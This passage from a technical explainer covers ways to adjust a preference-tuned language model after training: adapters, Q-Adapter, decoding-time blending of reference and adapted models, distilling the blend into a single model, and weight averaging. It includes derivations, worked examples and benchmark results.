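Training a different kind of adapter can also weaken a model's existing abilities. Zhu and colleagues copied a model's bottom layer, placed the copy in front of the original layers and trained only the copy. The copy starts by passing its input through unchanged, so the model initially behaves as before. They trained it with DPO on single-question conversations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score on the first question of a conversation benchmark rose from 7.43 to 8.21 out of 10, but the score on the follow-up question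 fell from 7.01 to 6.70. Full fine-tuning on the same data raised both scores. Training the copy left the original layers intact but changed the input they received.

One dependable advantage of adapters is that the developer can remove them. An assistant could use the adapter for everyday questions and switch it off when asked to draft a contract.

#### Q-Adapter

An earlier method, *Q-Adapter* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses an adapter to preserve alignment explicitly. It starts from a preference-tuned model and is designed to maximise the sum of two rewards, the unknown one behind the model's existing alignment and a new one.

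The closed-form optimum shows why the old reward can remain unknown. Suppose the aligned model is itself the optimum for an old reward $r_1$, starting from an earlier model $\pi_0$. Its probabilities are then proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta}$. Adapting it to a new reward $r_2$ with the same β multiplies them by $e^{r_2/\beta}$, which gives

$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

The aligned model's probabilities supply the old reward, $r_1$, so in theory an ordinary KL penalty towards that model already balances $r_1$ against the new reward. Q-Adapter reaches a similar target by training an adapter to estimate how the new reward should change each token's weight.

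Li and colleagues report that the method retained knowledge and learned new preferences better than the alternatives they tried on Llama 3.1. In its original form, though, it requires new human comparisons. A developer could presumably use a scorer to label the pairs instead, as with DPO.

### Blending the original and adapted models

After the adaptation, the developer can combine the predictions of the original and adapted models. Liu and colleagues call this decoding-time realignment and show that, in theory, it is the same as retraining with a different β.

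The optimum at a coefficient β satisfies $\pi^*_\beta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the adapted model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising that ratio to a power λ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, and multiplying by the reference probability gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda}=\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\,\left(\pi^*_\beta\right)^{\lambda}$$

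The left side is the optimum for a coefficient of β/λ. The right side is a geometric mixture, a weighted product of the two models' probabilities, which equals the reference model at λ = 0 and the adapted model at λ = 1. Setting λ to 0.5 is equivalent to doubling β, and setting λ to 2 is equivalent to halving β. If the 100-word assistant has reached the optimum at β = 0.2, with a pass rate of 97%, mixing it equally with the reference model gives the optimum at β = 0.4, where the pass rate is 75%.

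Nobody can compute the mixture for whole responses, so Liu and colleagues mix the two models at each token. Suppose the assistant has finished a sentence at 95 words, and the only two options are to stop or to continue. The reference model gives stopping a probability of 0.2, and the adapted model gives it 0.9. At equal weights:

1. For stopping, $\sqrt{0.2\times0.9}=0.424$.
2. For continuing, $\sqrt{0.8\times0.1}=0.283$.
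3. Dividing each by their sum, 0.707, gives 0.6 for stopping and 0.4 for continuing.

This takes one line of code, because a language model outputs logits, which are unnormalised log-probabilities. The code adds λ times the adapted model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's and converts the sum into probabilities.

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation on a task much like the word limit. They trained a small summarising model with a reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and compared blends with models retrained at the corresponding values of β. The blends and the retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar length. In both cases, the quality of the summaries fell as more of them met the length requirement.

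Mathematically, a blend changes only how far the model moves, so it weakens wanted and unwanted changes together. If the adapted assistant has learned to give empty replies, a blend will give fewer of them but break the word limit more often. CALIF's likelihood band, however, treats a useful short answer differently from a canned one.

The approximation becomes less reliable above λ = 1, where the blend goes beyond the adapted model. In Liu and colleagues' examples, high values of λ produced run-together words and incoherent text.

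Blending also doubles the time and memory each response needs, because both models have to run. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using it to choose β and then retraining once. They did this with Zephyr-7B, a chat model whose developers had used DPO with β = 0.1. Results from the blends suggested that β = 0.2 would work almost as well. The retrained model scored 7.23 on the conversation benchmark, against 7.37 for the original, but did better on a set of general tests because it kept more of its mathematical ability.

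#### Training the blend into one model

Zhu and colleagues avoid having to run two models by training a single model to reproduce the blend. They start with a copy of the reference model and train it to match the blend's probabilities at each token.

Their reference was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that writes very long solutions. The adapted model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other developers had made by training the reference on mathematics for 3,800 GPU-hours. Zhu and colleagues needed only 200 steps with 16 examples each. The table gives accuracy on three sets of competition problems and the average reduction in tokens relative to the reference.

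| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | – |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17.4% |
| Adapted model | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 33.9% |
| Blend, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37.5% |
| Blend, λ = 2 | 37.5% | 28.3% | 85.0% | 42.1% |
| Blend, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 50.8% |
| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.2% | 25.0% | 81.4% | 54.63% |
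| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.6% | 15.4% | 75.9% | 60.5% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise the 54.63% reduction, which they say involves no loss in performance. That is fair relative to the reference model, but the resulting model is 4 to 8 points less accurate than the adapted model on all three tests, and one more repetition halves its accuracy on AIME 2024. The blend at λ = 1.5 is the more attractive result because it is at least as accurate as the adapted model and uses slightly fewer tokens.

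In the repeated runs, the researchers blended the reference model with the model they had just trained. According to the formula, repeating λ = 2 once is equivalent to using λ = 4, but the repeated run shortened the solutions more than λ = 10 did. Training far beyond the adapted model evidently doesn't follow the theory closely, so a developer should test each value of λ instead of relying on the equivalent β.

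If the 100-word assistant's adaptation had gone too far, a value below 1 would be the natural choice. But these experiments measured only mathematics, so they don't show whether a blend restores lost refusals. Values above 1 call for some caution. With Zhu and colleagues' adapter, which lets the user set λ for each response, raising λ from 1 to 2 improved Qwen2.5-7B's score on first questions from 8.21 to 8.51 but lowered its score on follow-up questions from 6.70 to 5.58.

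#### Averaging the weights

The cheapest way to combine the models is to average their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adapted}}$$

Averaging the reference and adapted weights needs no further training, and the resulting model runs as fast as either original. It is especially simple with LoRA, where the reference weights are $W_0$ and the adapted weights are $W_0+BA$. The weighted average is then $W_0+\lambda BA$, so the developer can try different strengths of adaptation by changing $\lambda$.

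Averaging weights differs from averaging predictions because a network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so the link to β no longer holds, even in theory. Liu and colleagues compared the two on Zephyr-7B for values of λ from 0 to 2. Averaging the weights worked, but gave lower scores on the conversation benchmark than mixing the logits.

A single λ for the whole network also reduces the new behaviour everywhere, including in layers that have little to do with the loss. Newer methods are more selective. SafeMERGE (2025), for example, merges only some layers to preserve a fine-tuned model's safety. Averaging takes minutes with any of these methods, so a developer can easily make several candidates and test each one for adoption of the new behaviour, general capability and refusals.
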